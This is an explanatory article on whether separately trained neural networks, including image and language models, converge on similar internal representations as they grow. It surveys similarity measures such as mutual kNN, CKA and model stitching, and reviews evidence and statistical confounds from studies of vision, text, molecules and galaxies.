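# Do larger neural networks converge on the same internal representations?

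## What does it mean for two neural networks to share a representation?

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as a label or the next word, through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. Engineers choose the general form of the calculation, and a training procedure then adjusts its millions or billions of constants, called weights, until the outputs fit a large set of examples. Between input and output, the network computes long lists of intermediate numbers. Since at least 2000, researchers have asked whether separately trained networks arrive at similar lists.

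Some measurements suggest that networks' representations grow more alike as the networks get larger, even between an image network and a text network. Huh, Cheung and colleagues proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Convergence here means that the representations of separately trained networks agree more as the networks become larger or more capable. The degree of agreement is called representational alignment, which is unrelated to aligning AI systems with human values. Whether convergence is happening depends a good deal on what counts as agreement.

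### Layers, activations and representations

A neural network is made of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies it by a table of weights, adds constants, and usually applies a simple nonlinear function to each result, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. It then passes the new list on. Each position in the list is a neuron, and the number at that position for a given input is the neuron's activation. The whole list at one layer is the network's representation of the input at that layer. "Representation" can also mean the rule that produces these lists, so we can talk about the representation at layer 12 without having a particular input in mind.

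A list of 768 numbers specifies a point in a 768-dimensional space, just as two numbers specify a point on a map. We can therefore talk about distances between representations and directions in activation space.

*Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), a survey of the field, describes the usual way to compare two networks. Researchers run the same inputs through both, pick a layer in each, and record the activations in two tables with one row per input and one column per neuron. To compare an image network with a text network, they use paired inputs. Huh and colleagues used pictures from Wikipedia and their captions, so row 17 holds the activations for a picture in one table and for its caption in the other.

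### Why neurons do not line up

The order of neurons in a hidden layer is arbitrary, so comparing the first column of one table with the first column of the other doesn't show whether two networks share a representation. If you swap two neurons in a hidden layer along with their weights, the network computes exactly the same function. *Exploring the Complexity of Deep Neural Networks through Functional Equivalence* (2023) points out that this holds whatever nonlinear function the layer uses. A layer of 100 neurons has about 10¹⁵⁸ possible orderings.

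Sorting the neurons would not be enough either. Suppose a small network has one neuron for fur and one for wheels, so a dog gets the activations (1, 0) and a bus gets (0, 1). In a second network, one neuron responds to fur minus wheels and the other to fur plus wheels, each divided by √2. The dog gets (0.71, 0.71) and the bus gets (−0.71, 0.71). No neuron in the second network responds to fur alone or wheels alone, but its activations are just those of the first network rotated by 45 degrees. The dog and the bus are 1.41 apart in both networks, and the next layer can undo the rotation.

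Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) show in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* that, in general, replacing the activations X with XA and the next layer's weights W with A⁻¹W leaves the product XW unchanged, for any invertible matrix A. The same identity covers scale, since a network can multiply all its activations by ten if the next layer divides by ten.

The matrix A can be any invertible matrix, not only a rotation, so it may stretch some directions and squash others. Researchers disagree about whether a comparison should ignore those changes too. Raghu and colleagues argued in 2017 that it should, because the next layer can always reverse them. Kornblith and colleagues disagreed. They proved that a score which ignores every invertible linear change gives the same value to all full-rank representations once a layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs,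 so with 1,000 pictures and 1,000 neurons the score carries no information. They also observed that networks that start from different random weights develop similar directions of greatest variation, and that training is sensitive to scale, so the amount of stretch is not arbitrary in practice. They advised ignoring the order of neurons, rotation and uniform scaling, but counting uneven stretching as a real difference.

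Even rotating a representation can make it harder to interpret. Klabunde and colleagues mention word representations whose axes have fixed meanings, such as a scale from "bright" to "dark". After a rotation, the axes no longer have those meanings.

### Three senses of "the same representation"

When people say that two networks share a representation, they may mean that the relations among inputs are the same in both, so pictures with similar activations in one network also have similar activations in the other. They may also mean that a simple, usually linear, map converts one network's activations into the other's, or that both networks represent the same individual features. A feature is a property of the input, such as fur or the French language, that a model represents, usually as a single direction in activation space.

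Two networks can share relations between inputs to different degrees. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) separates which inputs are related from how far apart they are. For example, two networks can both place the wolf as the dog's nearest neighbour, but at different distances. Networks with the same full geometry must also have the same neighbours, but the converse is false, as *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) notes.

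Two representations can be related by a linear map and still differ in which inputs are close together. Take four pictures: a dog indoors, a dog outdoors, a bus indoors and a bus outdoors. One network places animals and vehicles 2 units apart along one axis, and indoor and outdoor scenes 1 unit apart along another, so the indoor dog's nearest neighbour is the outdoor dog. A second network has the same two axes but places indoor and outdoor scenes 4 units apart, so the indoor dog's nearest neighbour is the indoor bus. Both networks contain the same two features, and multiplying the indoor-outdoor axis by four turns the first representation into the second, but every picture's nearest neighbour is different in the two networks.

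Conversely, if the inner products between all pairs of inputs are exactly the same in both networks, a rotation or reflection carries one set of points onto the other, once the narrower representation is padded with zeros. Matching nearest neighbours doesn't guarantee even a linear map. Suppose one network places four inputs at 0, 1, 10 and 11 on a line, and another places them at 0, 1, 100 and 101. Each input has the same nearest neighbour in both networks, but no linear map, even with an added constant, takes the first arrangement to the second.

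In the fur-and-wheels example, the geometry matches perfectly and a rotation links the two networks, yet no neuron in one corresponds to a neuron in the other. The second network still has a direction for fur, which runs diagonally between its neurons. More generally, if an invertible linear map links two networks, any feature that can be read off along a direction in the first can also be read off along a direction in the second. The second network's own computations may or may not make special use of that direction.

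Shared features give a linear map between two networks' representations only if they make up all of both representations and each feature's strength can be read linearly from the activations. The second condition can fail when a network represents more features than it has neurons, because the features' directions then overlap.

Klabunde and colleagues warn that two networks can give similar outputs while using dissimilar representations. If their outputs differ, their representations must also differ at some layer, unless the difference comes from the final layer alone.

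### Scores for the relations among inputs

Most scores avoid the problem of matching neurons by way of the kernel, also called the Gram matrix. It is the table of similarities between all pairs of inputs under one representation. If f is the representation and x₁, x₂, … are the inputs, the usual entry is an inner product:

K(i, j) = f(xᵢ) · f(xⱼ)

A layer's kernel is a table of the similarities between every pair of inputs. Each similarity is computed by multiplying the two inputs' activations neuron by neuron and adding up the results. Reordering the neurons or rotating the activation space doesn't change the entries, and uniform scaling multiplies them all by the same factor. The table has one row and one column per input, regardless of the number of neurons, so networks of different widths can be compared. For captioned pictures, one kernel holds the similarities among the pictures and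 the other holds the similarities among the captions.

Mutual kNN, the score on which Huh and colleagues chiefly relied, keeps only a small part of this information. For each input i, list its k nearest neighbours under one model, N(i), and under the other, N′(i). The score is the average share of neighbours that the two lists have in common:

mutual kNN = (1/n) Σᵢ |N(i) ∩ N′(i)| / k

Here n is the number of inputs. The set searched for neighbours is called the gallery. Its size matters because a larger gallery contains more candidates for each place on the list of neighbours.

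A made-up example with six captioned pictures and k = 2 shows the arithmetic. For simplicity, each model has a single neuron, so each picture or caption gets one number, and its nearest neighbours are those with the closest numbers. The image model arranges the pictures mainly by setting, while the text model arranges the captions mainly by subject.

| Picture | Image model | Text model | Two nearest (image) | Two nearest (text) | In common |
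|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Surfer on a beach | 0 | 0 | 2, 3 | 2, 3 | 2 |
| 2. Dog on a beach | 1 | 4 | 1, 3 | 3, 4 | 1 |
| 3. Dog on a sofa | 5 | 5 | 4, 5 | 2, 4 | 1 |
| 4. Cat on a sofa | 6 | 7 | 3, 5 | 3, 2 | 1 |
| 5. Toy bus on a sofa | 8 | 12 | 4, 3 | 6, 4 | 1 |
| 6. Bus in a street | 14 | 13 | 5, 4 | 5, 4 | 2 |

The lists share 8 of 12 places, so mutual kNN is 8/12, or 0.67, though two unrelated models would average 0.4 on a gallery this small. Some researchers divide by the number of distinct neighbours in the two lists combined instead of by k. Klabunde and colleagues describe this version, the Jaccard similarity, which gives 0.56 here. Scores from different papers are therefore not always comparable.

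Mutual kNN doesn't change as long as the neighbour lists stay the same. If the street bus moves from 14 to 140 in the image model, its two nearest neighbours are still the toy bus and the cat, no other list contains it, and the score stays at 0.67. Huh and colleagues defend this tolerance by arguing that the exact similarity between unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter.

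Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues introduced for comparing networks, takes in the whole kernel. In its linear form, let X and Y be the two activation tables after subtracting each neuron's average over the inputs. Then:

linear CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

The double bars stand for the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The calculation amounts to multiplying matching entries of the two centred kernels, adding the products, and dividing by the product of the kernels' norms. The result runs from 0 to 1. It changes under uneven stretching, but not under reordering, rotation, uniform scaling or the addition of a constant to a neuron.

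With one neuron per model, linear CKA is the square of the ordinary correlation, and for the six pictures it equals 0.86. Moving the street bus to 140 lowers it to 0.42 without changing any of the neighbour lists.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) is older and comes from neuroscience. For n inputs, one computes the dissimilarity between each pair in each system, then correlates the two resulting lists of n(n − 1)/2 values. *Representational geometry*, a 2013 review, explains that comparing dissimilarities avoids the need to map, say, single neurons in a brain to the units of a model, as a direct comparison of activity patterns would require. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) describes the table of dissimilarities as a record of which distinctions between stimuli a representation emphasises and which it plays down.

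Whether a change to a representation affects its RSA score depends on how RSA measures and compares distances. With straight-line distance and Spearman's correlation, which uses only the ranks of the values, the score stays the same under rotation, uniform scaling and any other change that keeps the distances in the same order. Kriegeskorte and colleagues, who proposed the method in 2008, measured the similarity of two inputs by the correlation of their activation lists. A rotation can then change the score, because correlation depends on each list's average over neurons and a rotation changes that average. For the 15 pairs formed by the six pictures, RSA with straight-line distance and Spearman's correlation gives 0.73, or 0.62 once the street bus has moved.

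The same six pictures yield 0.67, 0.86 or 0.73, depending on how we measure agreement. A CKA of 0.86 does not indicate closer agreement than a mutual kNN of 0.67, and Gröger and colleagues caution that the two raw scores are not comparable.

### Testing for a map

The direct way to look for a linear map is regression. Fit the matrix W that best predicts one network's activations from the other's, and report the share of variation that the prediction captures:

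R² = 1 − min ‖Y − XW‖² / ‖Y‖²

Applying an invertible linear transformation to the predicting network X does not change the R² of the best linear fit. The measure is not symmetric, since a rich representation may predict a poor one but not the reverse. It also has the problem that Kornblith and colleagues identified. If X has at least as many neurons as there are inputs, and the inputs' activation vectors are linearly independent, a linear map can fit any target exactly. A good fit is therefore informative only on inputs not used for fitting.

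Model stitching puts the map to work inside a network. Lenc and Vedaldi proposed it in 2015, and Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, developed it into a general method of comparison. Take the early layers of network B and the late layers of network A, and freeze the weights of both. Insert a small trainable map s between them, train only that map on A's task, and measure how much worse the joined network performs than A did alone:

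stitching penalty = minₛ Loss(late A ∘ s ∘ early B) − Loss(A)

The symbol ∘ means that the output of the part on its right feeds the part on its left. A penalty near zero means that A's late layers can use B's representation in place of their own. The kind of map allowed for s determines which differences raise the penalty. Differences in neuron order don't raise it if s may only reorder neurons, and neither do rotation and stretching if s may be any linear map. The map must stay simple, or it could learn the task by itself. To check for this, Bansal and colleagues stitched an untrained network with random weights to a trained one and found a high penalty, especially at later layers.

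Stitching also ignores anything the late layers do not use. Bansal and colleagues imagine adding 1,000 neurons of pure noise to a representation. This lowers CKA, but the stitching map can discard the noise. They also found that the two methods can disagree sharply on real networks. Networks that differed only in their random starting weights could be stitched together with an error penalty of at most 3%, while CKA between them varied and could drop to 0. Stitching is the more practical test of compatibility, and its penalty is measured in meaningful units, such as lost accuracy. But the result holds only for one task, and representations with a low penalty can still differ greatly in parts that the task does not depend on.

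### Features and the tools for finding them

Testing for shared features requires comparing individual parts of the networks. The simplest method pairs each neuron in one network with its most correlated neuron in the other, then averages the correlations. Klabunde and colleagues list several versions of this method. Reordering or rescaling the neurons does not change the average, but rotation does, so the method would miss the match in the fur-and-wheels example.

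Researchers therefore look for directions as well as neurons. They train a probe, a simple and often linear classifier, to read a property, such as whether a sentence is in French, from a model's activations. If the probe succeeds, the information is present and easy to extract, but the model may not use it. To change a model's behaviour, researchers can add a direction, called a steering vector, to its activations while it runs. For example, adding a direction for French might make the model answer in French.

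A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an auxiliary network that finds candidate features without a list of properties to look for. It rewrites each activation list x as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

x ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …

Here b is a constant, the d's are the dictionary's directions, and for any one input nearly all the strengths a are zero. The dictionary usually has many more directions than the layer has neurons. Researchers then inspect the inputs on which each direction is active and try to describe what those inputs have in common.

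All of these tools work with directions, so linear maps are important for reusing them across networks. If multiplying the activations of network A by a matrix M gives those of network B, a linear probe with weights w on B becomes a probe with weights Mw on A, with no further training. If we know only that the two networks agree on nearest neighbours, we can't convert the probe this way.

Convergence matters to people who want to verify a trained model's goals, because behavioural tests may not be enough to identify them and studying the model's internals is slow. If the next model shares the last one's features, or a simple map connects them, some of that work may carry over. Otherwise, investigators have to start again. They also need to describe the shared features well enough to predict what a model will do, and convergence alone does not guarantee that they can.

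## What evidence suggests that larger models grow more alike?

In their Platonic Representation Hypothesis, Huh and colleagues propose that neural networks with different objectives, training data and modalities (kinds of data, such as images or text) are converging to "a shared statistical model of reality in their representation spaces". They use "model of reality" to mean a representation of the joint distribution over the events that generate the data, which is roughly what happens in the world and what tends to happen together. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of objects outside. In this comparison, photographs and sentences are shadows cast by the world.

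The hypothesis makes two claims. The first is that all strong models represent things alike. Bansal and colleagues had named this the "Anna Karenina" scenario in 2021, after Tolstoy's line that all happy families are alike, and contrasted it with a "snowflakes" scenario in which every training run ends in its own incompatible representation. The second claim is that what strong models share reflects the world. The first claim could be true without the second, for example if all strong models had picked up the same quirks of the same photographs.

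Agreement between models is stronger evidence of convergence when their training data differ, as Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026) explains. Quirks of a shared dataset could make models agree, but that explanation is less likely when the datasets differ, and even less likely when one model has seen only images and the other only text.

### Early comparisons of image networks

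The first studies used only images. In *Convergent Learning* (2015), Li, Yosinski and colleagues trained four copies of one classifier on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, varying only the random starting weights. All four networks reached 58.7% to 58.8% accuracy. Li and colleagues paired each neuron with its most correlated counterpart in another network. In the first layer, the best pairs had correlations near 1 and the worst about 0.3. The researchers concluded that the networks shared a core of features, but that some rarer features matched no single neuron in the other network. They also found groups of neurons that covered the same small subspace in both networks but divided it along different directions, much as in the fur-and-wheels example.

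In *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, first posted in 2014, Lenc and Vedaldi introduced stitching and used it to compare networks trained on different data. Their target network misclassified 43% of ImageNet test photographs. When they replaced its first layer with that of a network trained on Places, a collection of scene photographs, the error stayed at 43%. When they replaced all five convolutional layers, it rose to 65%, compared with 50% when the layers came from another network trained on ImageNet. Huh and colleagues cite this work as a sign that different image datasets lead to similar representations. That fits the early layers, but the later ones depended a good deal on the dataset.

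Kornblith and colleagues tested whether agreement grows with size by training networks of different widths on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. As the networks became wider, the similarity between separately trained ones, measured by CKA, approached its maximum of 1, and the early layers reached high similarity at smaller widths than the later ones. In the layer just before the output, however, two networks shared only about ten dimensions, the same as the number of classes. Sorting the same pictures into the same ten classes may force networks to agree on those dimensions.

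Labels can't fully explain the similarity. Bansal and colleagues stitched the early layers of networks trained on unlabelled ImageNet photographs to the late layers of a network trained with labels, and the error rose by at most about 5%. The early layers of a wide network also improved a narrower one, while the narrow network's early layers did not improve the wide one. Similarly, layers from a network trained on 25,000 images improved one trained on 10,000. The stronger networks could easily have learned features that the weaker ones couldn't use, so these results show more than resemblance. But the networks mostly shared an architecture, and all of them worked with images.

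### Seventy-eight image models

Huh and colleagues assembled a much more varied collection of 78 image models. They measured each model's competence on the 19 image-classification tasks in the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark by training a linear probe on its representation for each task. They counted a task as solved if the model reached at least 80% of the best score among the 78.

They then grouped the models by competence and calculated the average mutual kNN within each group, using each image's ten nearest neighbours among 1,000 scene photographs from Places-365. Models that solved more tasks had more similar representations. The weak models differed from one another and from the strong ones, as the Anna Karenina scenario predicts.

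The experiment links agreement to competence across a wide range of models, but it doesn't isolate the effect of size, because architecture, training method and data vary along with competence. Sixty of the 78 models are ResNets, an older type of image network, trained by a contrastive method, which pulls the representations of related images together and pushes others apart. Many of these learned from artificial images. Another ResNet was untrained. The remaining 17 models are vision transformers, a newer type, in sizes from "tiny" to "giant". The strong models may agree partly because they have more of their training in common.

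### Pictures and captions

In the best-known experiment, Huh and colleagues compared image models with language models on 1,024 pairs of Wikipedia pictures and captions, again with k = 10. The language models came from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families, and Quanta Magazine reports that there were 11. The image models were vision transformers of various sizes, trained in five different ways.

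A language model produces a separate activation list for each token, a word or piece of a word, so the researchers averaged over the tokens to get a single list for each caption. They then compared the layers of the two models pair by pair and kept the highest score. These choices affect the result. When they used only the last token of the caption, they found no strong sign of agreement. They saw a similar trend again, at slightly lower scores, when they prompted the language model to complete a description of the image.

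The language models were ranked by how well they predicted about four million tokens of web text. Each model's score was one minus the number of bits it needed per byte of text. A model that predicts well needs fewer bits, so it scores higher. Agreement with the image models rose roughly in a straight line with this score, and it also rose with the strength of the image model.

CLIP, an image model trained on pictures paired with text, agreed with the language models more than the other image models did, and fine-tuning it to classify ImageNet photographs reduced the agreement. This helps confirm that the score responds to what a model has learned about language. But CLIP's training explicitly brings pictures and their descriptions together, so evidence of spontaneous convergence has to come from the models trained without captions.

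Language models whose representations agreed more with those of DINOv2, an image model trained without labels, also did better on two tests of reasoning. Scores on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, rose linearly with agreement. Scores on GSM8K, a set of math word problems, seemed to rise sharply only at higher levels of agreement. Huh and colleagues had predicted such a link because a more accurate representation of reality should be more useful. But better language models tend to be better at many things, so the correlation doesn't show that agreeing with an image model helps a language model solve math problems.

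The highest agreement in the main experiment was about 0.16 out of a possible 1, which means that a picture and its caption shared, on average, fewer than two of their ten neighbours. Two random lists of ten from a gallery this size would share about 0.1 neighbours, for a score of 0.01, so 0.16 is far above chance but also far below full agreement. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is mostly noise or consists of major differences that still need explaining. Some of the gap probably reflects what captions omit, since agreement was higher with more detailed captions.

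The result also depends on the similarity score. When Huh and colleagues first tried CKA, they saw only a very weak trend, even among models of the same modality. They then tried centred kernel nearest-neighbour alignment (CKNNA), which applies CKA only to inputs that are near neighbours in both models. The trend was clear for small neighbourhoods and became less clear as the neighbourhoods grew. Their main evidence is therefore about which inputs the models place close together, which is much less than a complete statistical model of the world.

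Phillip Isola, the paper's senior author, told Quanta Magazine that half the research community calls the hypothesis obvious and the other half calls it obviously wrong. Alexei Efros of the University of California, Berkeley, who has advised three of the four authors, thinks they are wrong. He points out that Wikipedia's pictures and captions contain very similar information by design, whereas much of what people see is hard to put into words, which is why they visit art museums instead of just reading the catalogues. Christopher Wolfram of the University of Chicago objects that a single dataset can't show how far a result generalises.

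Isola accepts that the question is unsettled, but he finds cases of convergence more compelling than cases without it because he thinks science should look for universals. That may be a good way to choose what to study, but it doesn't answer Wolfram's objection, since a pattern that appears only on well-matched captions would not be universal. Jeff Clune of the University of British Columbia doubts that any simple explanation can account for systems with a trillion parameters.

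### Molecules, materials and proteins

Studies in the natural sciences test the hypothesis on other kinds of data. These tests are harder than the hypothesis requires, because Huh and colleagues limited their argument to systems that perform well on many tasks. They gave protein structure prediction as an example of a narrow task whose models might not converge with others.

Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*, compared 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. Some take a molecule as a string of characters, such as CCO for ethanol, and others take the positions of its atoms. Agreement between these two types, measured with CKNNA, was higher than the best values Huh and colleagues reported between language and vision. Edamadaka and colleagues explain that, for the small, stable molecules tested,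 the string contains most of the important structural information. Agreement between protein models that read sequences and those that read structures was almost twice as high as in the best cases for small molecules.

Given the same strings, three general language models (versions of DeepSeek R1, Qwen3 and GPT OSS) agreed with the atom-position models about as much as the specialised string models did.

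The researchers measured how well each materials model predicted the energy of 1,000 structures from OMat24, a large dataset of simulated materials. The more accurate the model, the more its representation resembled that of the most accurate one, Meta's UMA Medium. Some of this trend may come from shared training data. UMA Medium and many of the other models were trained on OMat24, and the study found that on familiar materials, a model's dataset shaped its representation more than its architecture did. However, the trend also appeared within families such as EquiformerV2. Among versions trained on the same data, the larger and more accurate ones had representations closer to UMA Medium's.

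MACE-OFF was an exception. It predicted the energies of small molecules well, but its representations had little in common with those of the other good models. Edamadaka and colleagues suggest that it had learned a solution that works only for a narrow range of chemistry, and they note that it does substantially worse than a leading model, Orb V3, on a broader benchmark. This explanation is plausible, but it also preserves the rule that strong models are alike by raising the standard for what counts as strong.

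On materials similar to their training data, good models had similar representations, while weak models' representations differed from one another. On the larger and more complex molecules of OMol25, which were unlike the training data, nearly all the models predicted energies poorly, yet their representations contained almost the same information. These representations were simplified and left out important chemistry, and they now grouped by architecture instead of by training data. Edamadaka and colleagues conclude that present models do not yet encode truly universal structure. Their result also shows that high agreement isn't a reliable sign of accuracy, because models may agree when they all miss the same things.

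*Imperial study finds AI models share a common "language" for materials* reports a separate project on models that predict the forces between atoms. Researchers at Imperial College London mapped seven leading models into one space by describing each atomic environment relative to a set of "anchor" environments. The common space preserved known chemical relationships, including periodic trends. This is evidence that the models resemble one another, but it doesn't show whether they become more alike as they grow.

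### Galaxies

Two models can have similar internal representations without representing the world accurately. Astronomy offers a way to check accuracy, because astronomers have independent estimates of the physical properties of many galaxies. In *The Platonic Universe* (2025, since revised), Borrell, Dillmann and colleagues used these estimates to test eleven families of models, with between 15 million and 28 billion parameters. The families included supervised and self-supervised image models, a video model and models that combine vision with language. Only two, AstroPT and Specformer, were trained mainly on astronomical data.

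The researchers used images from the James Webb Space Telescope and two ground-based surveys, along with spectra, which record a galaxy's light at each wavelength. They trained linear probes to predict three properties from the image representations: redshift (a guide to distance), the total mass of a galaxy's stars, and the rate at which it forms new stars relative to that mass. Larger models generally predicted these properties more accurately. The rank correlation between model size and accuracy was 0.51 for the Webb images and 0.59 for the ground-based images.

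Borrell and colleagues then made 96 comparisons in which the Platonic hypothesis predicts more agreement at the larger size. Some compared neighbouring sizes within a family, and others compared one model's representations of the same galaxies seen through different instruments. They corrected the scores for the agreement that randomly re-paired galaxies would produce. Mutual kNN rose in 60 of the 96 comparisons, or 62%, compared with the 50% expected by chance. CKA showed no significant trend. The reported p-value for mutual kNN, 0.02, assumes that the comparisons are independent, but many of them share models, so the evidence is probably weaker than that figure suggests.

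In Meta's DINOv3 family, by contrast, similarity rose in only 9 of 27 comparisons. Its smaller models had learned to imitate a single large one. The larger they were, the more closely they generally matched this teacher, and the less they agreed with models from other families. Larger versions of the vision-language family PaliGemma have a bigger language component but the same image component, and the largest encoded less about the galaxies than the smaller ones. Whether adding parameters produces convergence evidently depends on where they are added and what the model learns to match.

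Without DINOv3, agreement rose in 51 of 69 comparisons, or 74%. Borrell and colleagues left the DINOv3 family out of their remaining tests after seeing how it behaved, so the later results look somewhat tidier than they would with the full set of models.

In those tests, models agreed more about neighbours when they encoded the physical properties better. Within families, the rank correlation was about 0.7. The relation held even between images and spectra, which share almost no low-level patterns, and it remained after the researchers controlled for parameter count. They also removed the directions that the probes had used to read the three properties from 21 pairs of image models. This lowered both mutual kNN and CKA in every pair, while removing random directions lowered neither. The result supports the claim about reality more directly than the caption experiment does, because it ties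 some of the agreement to measurable facts about galaxies. However, three properties are a small part of what a representation might contain.

The first version of *The Platonic Universe*, by Duraphe, Smith and colleagues, reported that alignment generally increased with model capacity and took this as support for convergence toward a shared representation. The revised version instead supports the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, which Gröger and colleagues proposed in 2026. According to this hypothesis, networks converge only on which inputs are neighbours. That would explain why mutual kNN rose while CKA did not.

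### Which models researchers could test

Researchers need a model's activations to compute any of these scores, and outsiders can usually get them only if the developer releases the weights. Huh and colleagues downloaded their language models and the image models for the caption experiment from public collections. Borrell and colleagues list a public source for every model they used. The general language models in the chemistry study were also open, and the largest had 30 billion parameters. The strongest systems of 2026 have closed weights, and none of them appears in these comparisons. Unless their developers make the measurements, any claim that convergence continues among these systems is an extrapolation from smaller or older models.

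## Is the growing similarity an effect of model size on the measurements?

Larger models usually have more layers, and more neurons in each layer, than smaller ones. Gröger and colleagues argue that both differences raise the usual similarity scores even when two models have nothing in common. If so, scores may rise with model size even if the models are not becoming more alike.

### Chance agreement in wide networks

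If two activation tables contain independent random numbers and have many more columns than rows, their linear CKA is close to 1. Ideally, the score would be near zero, because the tables are unrelated.

The high CKA score comes from the diagonal of the kernel, which holds each input's similarity to itself. In a wide random representation, the activation lists of two different inputs are nearly at right angles, so their inner product is much smaller than either list's inner product with itself. Each kernel therefore has large numbers on the diagonal and small ones everywhere else. CKA multiplies matching entries of the two kernels and adds the products, so the diagonals alone produce a high score.

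The size of this effect depends on each representation's effective dimension, which is roughly the number of directions over which the activations spread evenly. A standard measure is the participation ratio of the centred kernel K:

PR = (sum of K's diagonal entries)² / (sum of all of K's squared entries)

If the activations vary along a single direction, PR is 1. If they vary equally along 100 directions, it is 100. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, use a classical result to give the exact average of linear CKA when n inputs are paired at random:

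expected CKA = √(PR₁ × PR₂) / (n − 1)

For d independent random features of equal variance, measured on n inputs, PR is about nd/(n + d). With 1,024 inputs and 512 neurons, this is 341, so the expected CKA is 341/1,023, or 0.33. With 4,096 neurons, PR is 819 and the expected CKA is 0.80.

The expected mutual kNN score for two unrelated models, by contrast, does not depend on their width. Each neighbour on one model's list has a chance of k/(n − 1) of also being on the other's, so with k = 10 and n = 1,024 inputs, the expected score is 10/1,023, or about 0.0098.

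| Expected score for unrelated random features, 1,024 inputs | Width 512 | Width 4,096 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| Unbiased CKA | 0 | 0 |
| RSA | 0 | 0 |
| Mutual kNN, k = 10 | 0.0098 | 0.0098 |
| Mutual kNN, k = 100 | 0.098 | 0.098 |

Unbiased CKA, also called debiased CKA, leaves out the diagonal and corrects for the remaining bias. RSA avoids the problem because it compares only pairs of different inputs.

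The activations of real networks are far from independent, so their effective dimension is much smaller than their width. In the early layers of the BLOOMZ language models, Shi and colleagues found a participation ratio of 134 for the smallest model, with 0.56 billion parameters, and between 242 and 249 for models with 1.7 billion or more. The resulting chance levels of CKA against image models are below 0.2, not 0.80. These levels are still large compared with the highest raw scores in this family, which average between 0.34 and 0.38.

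Width also inflates CKA when two representations do share some signal. Gröger and colleagues prove this for a simple case in which the shared portion is fixed. CKA on a fixed number of inputs then approaches 1 as width grows, however small that portion is. This may partly explain why Kornblith and colleagues found that CKA between separately trained networks approached 1 as the networks became wider.

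### The best of many layer pairs

Researchers usually don't know which layers of two models to compare, so they often compare all of them and report the highest score, as Huh and colleagues did. A 12-layer image model and a 24-layer language model have 288 pairs of layers, while the same image model and a 60-layer language model have 720. The highest score tends to rise by chance as the number of pairs grows, so deeper models can get higher scores without having more similar representations.

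Gröger and colleagues show that the average maximum for unrelated models is at most

μ + Cσ√(log M)

where M is the number of layer pairs, μ is the mean chance score, σ describes its spread and C is a constant. The bound grows slowly with M. In a simulation with random, unrelated layers, the highest CKA was nonetheless clearly larger for models with 128 layers than for models with two.

For real models and 1,024 inputs, luck of this kind seems to matter little. Shi and colleagues found that the highest score expected by chance from the whole search was only about 0.002 above the chance level of the layer pair where that level was highest. Searching more layers raises the score mainly when the search includes a layer with a high effective dimension, so in practice the second confounder works largely through the first.

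### Null calibration, step by step

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues measure how high the score goes when the pictures and captions are mismatched:

1. Compute the score for every pair of layers with the correct pairing, and keep the highest, T.
2. Shuffle the captions so that each picture has a random one. Use the same shuffle for every layer of the language model.
3. Recompute the score for every pair of layers, and again keep the highest.
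4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a few hundred times.
5. Sort these results together with T, and take as the threshold τ the value that about 95% of them do not exceed. With 500 shuffles, it is the 476th smallest of 501 values.
6. Rescale so that the threshold becomes 0 and perfect agreement stays at 1:

calibrated score = max(0, (T − τ) / (1 − τ))

A shuffle reorders the rows and columns of the language model's kernel without changing its values. The width, effective dimension and number of layers stay the same, and the shuffle removes only the correspondence between pictures and captions. Any agreement that remains must therefore come from something other than that correspondence.

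Rescaling removes most of the increase in the BLOOMZ averages. From the smallest model to the largest, the highest CKA rises from 0.336 to 0.384, but the threshold also rises, from 0.135 to 0.184. Putting these averages into the formula gives about 0.23 for the smallest model and 0.25 for the largest.

For two unrelated models, the calibrated score is above zero at most 5% of the time. This limit is guaranteed only if the inputs are interchangeable. If a gallery contains groups of related inputs, such as several photographs of the same building, the shuffles must preserve the grouping.

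### What remained after calibration

Gröger and colleagues repeated the caption experiment of Huh and colleagues with 17 image models and 12 language models (204 pairs). They calculated each score's correlation with the language models' capability before and after calibration.

| Score | Correlation before | Correlation after |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with a Gaussian kernel | 0.83 | 0.35 |
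| Unbiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual kNN, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Mutual kNN, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| CKNNA, k = 10 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

The Procrustes score measures how closely one set of points fits another after the best possible rotation or reflection. Because calibrating it takes a lot of computation, its row covers only the 48 pairs that involve DINOv2.

The trend became much weaker in the scores that depend on similarities across the whole gallery, but it remained in the neighbour scores. Comparisons between language models and video models showed the same difference, although the neighbour trend appeared only with the two larger video models. This difference also matches the results of the galaxy study by Borrell and colleagues.

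After calibration, all 204 pairs of models still agreed significantly more than chance on CKA, as well as on mutual kNN, so calibration did not show that the models' overall geometries are unrelated. The growth of CKA with capability largely disappeared, but a weak trend remained, with a correlation of 0.45.

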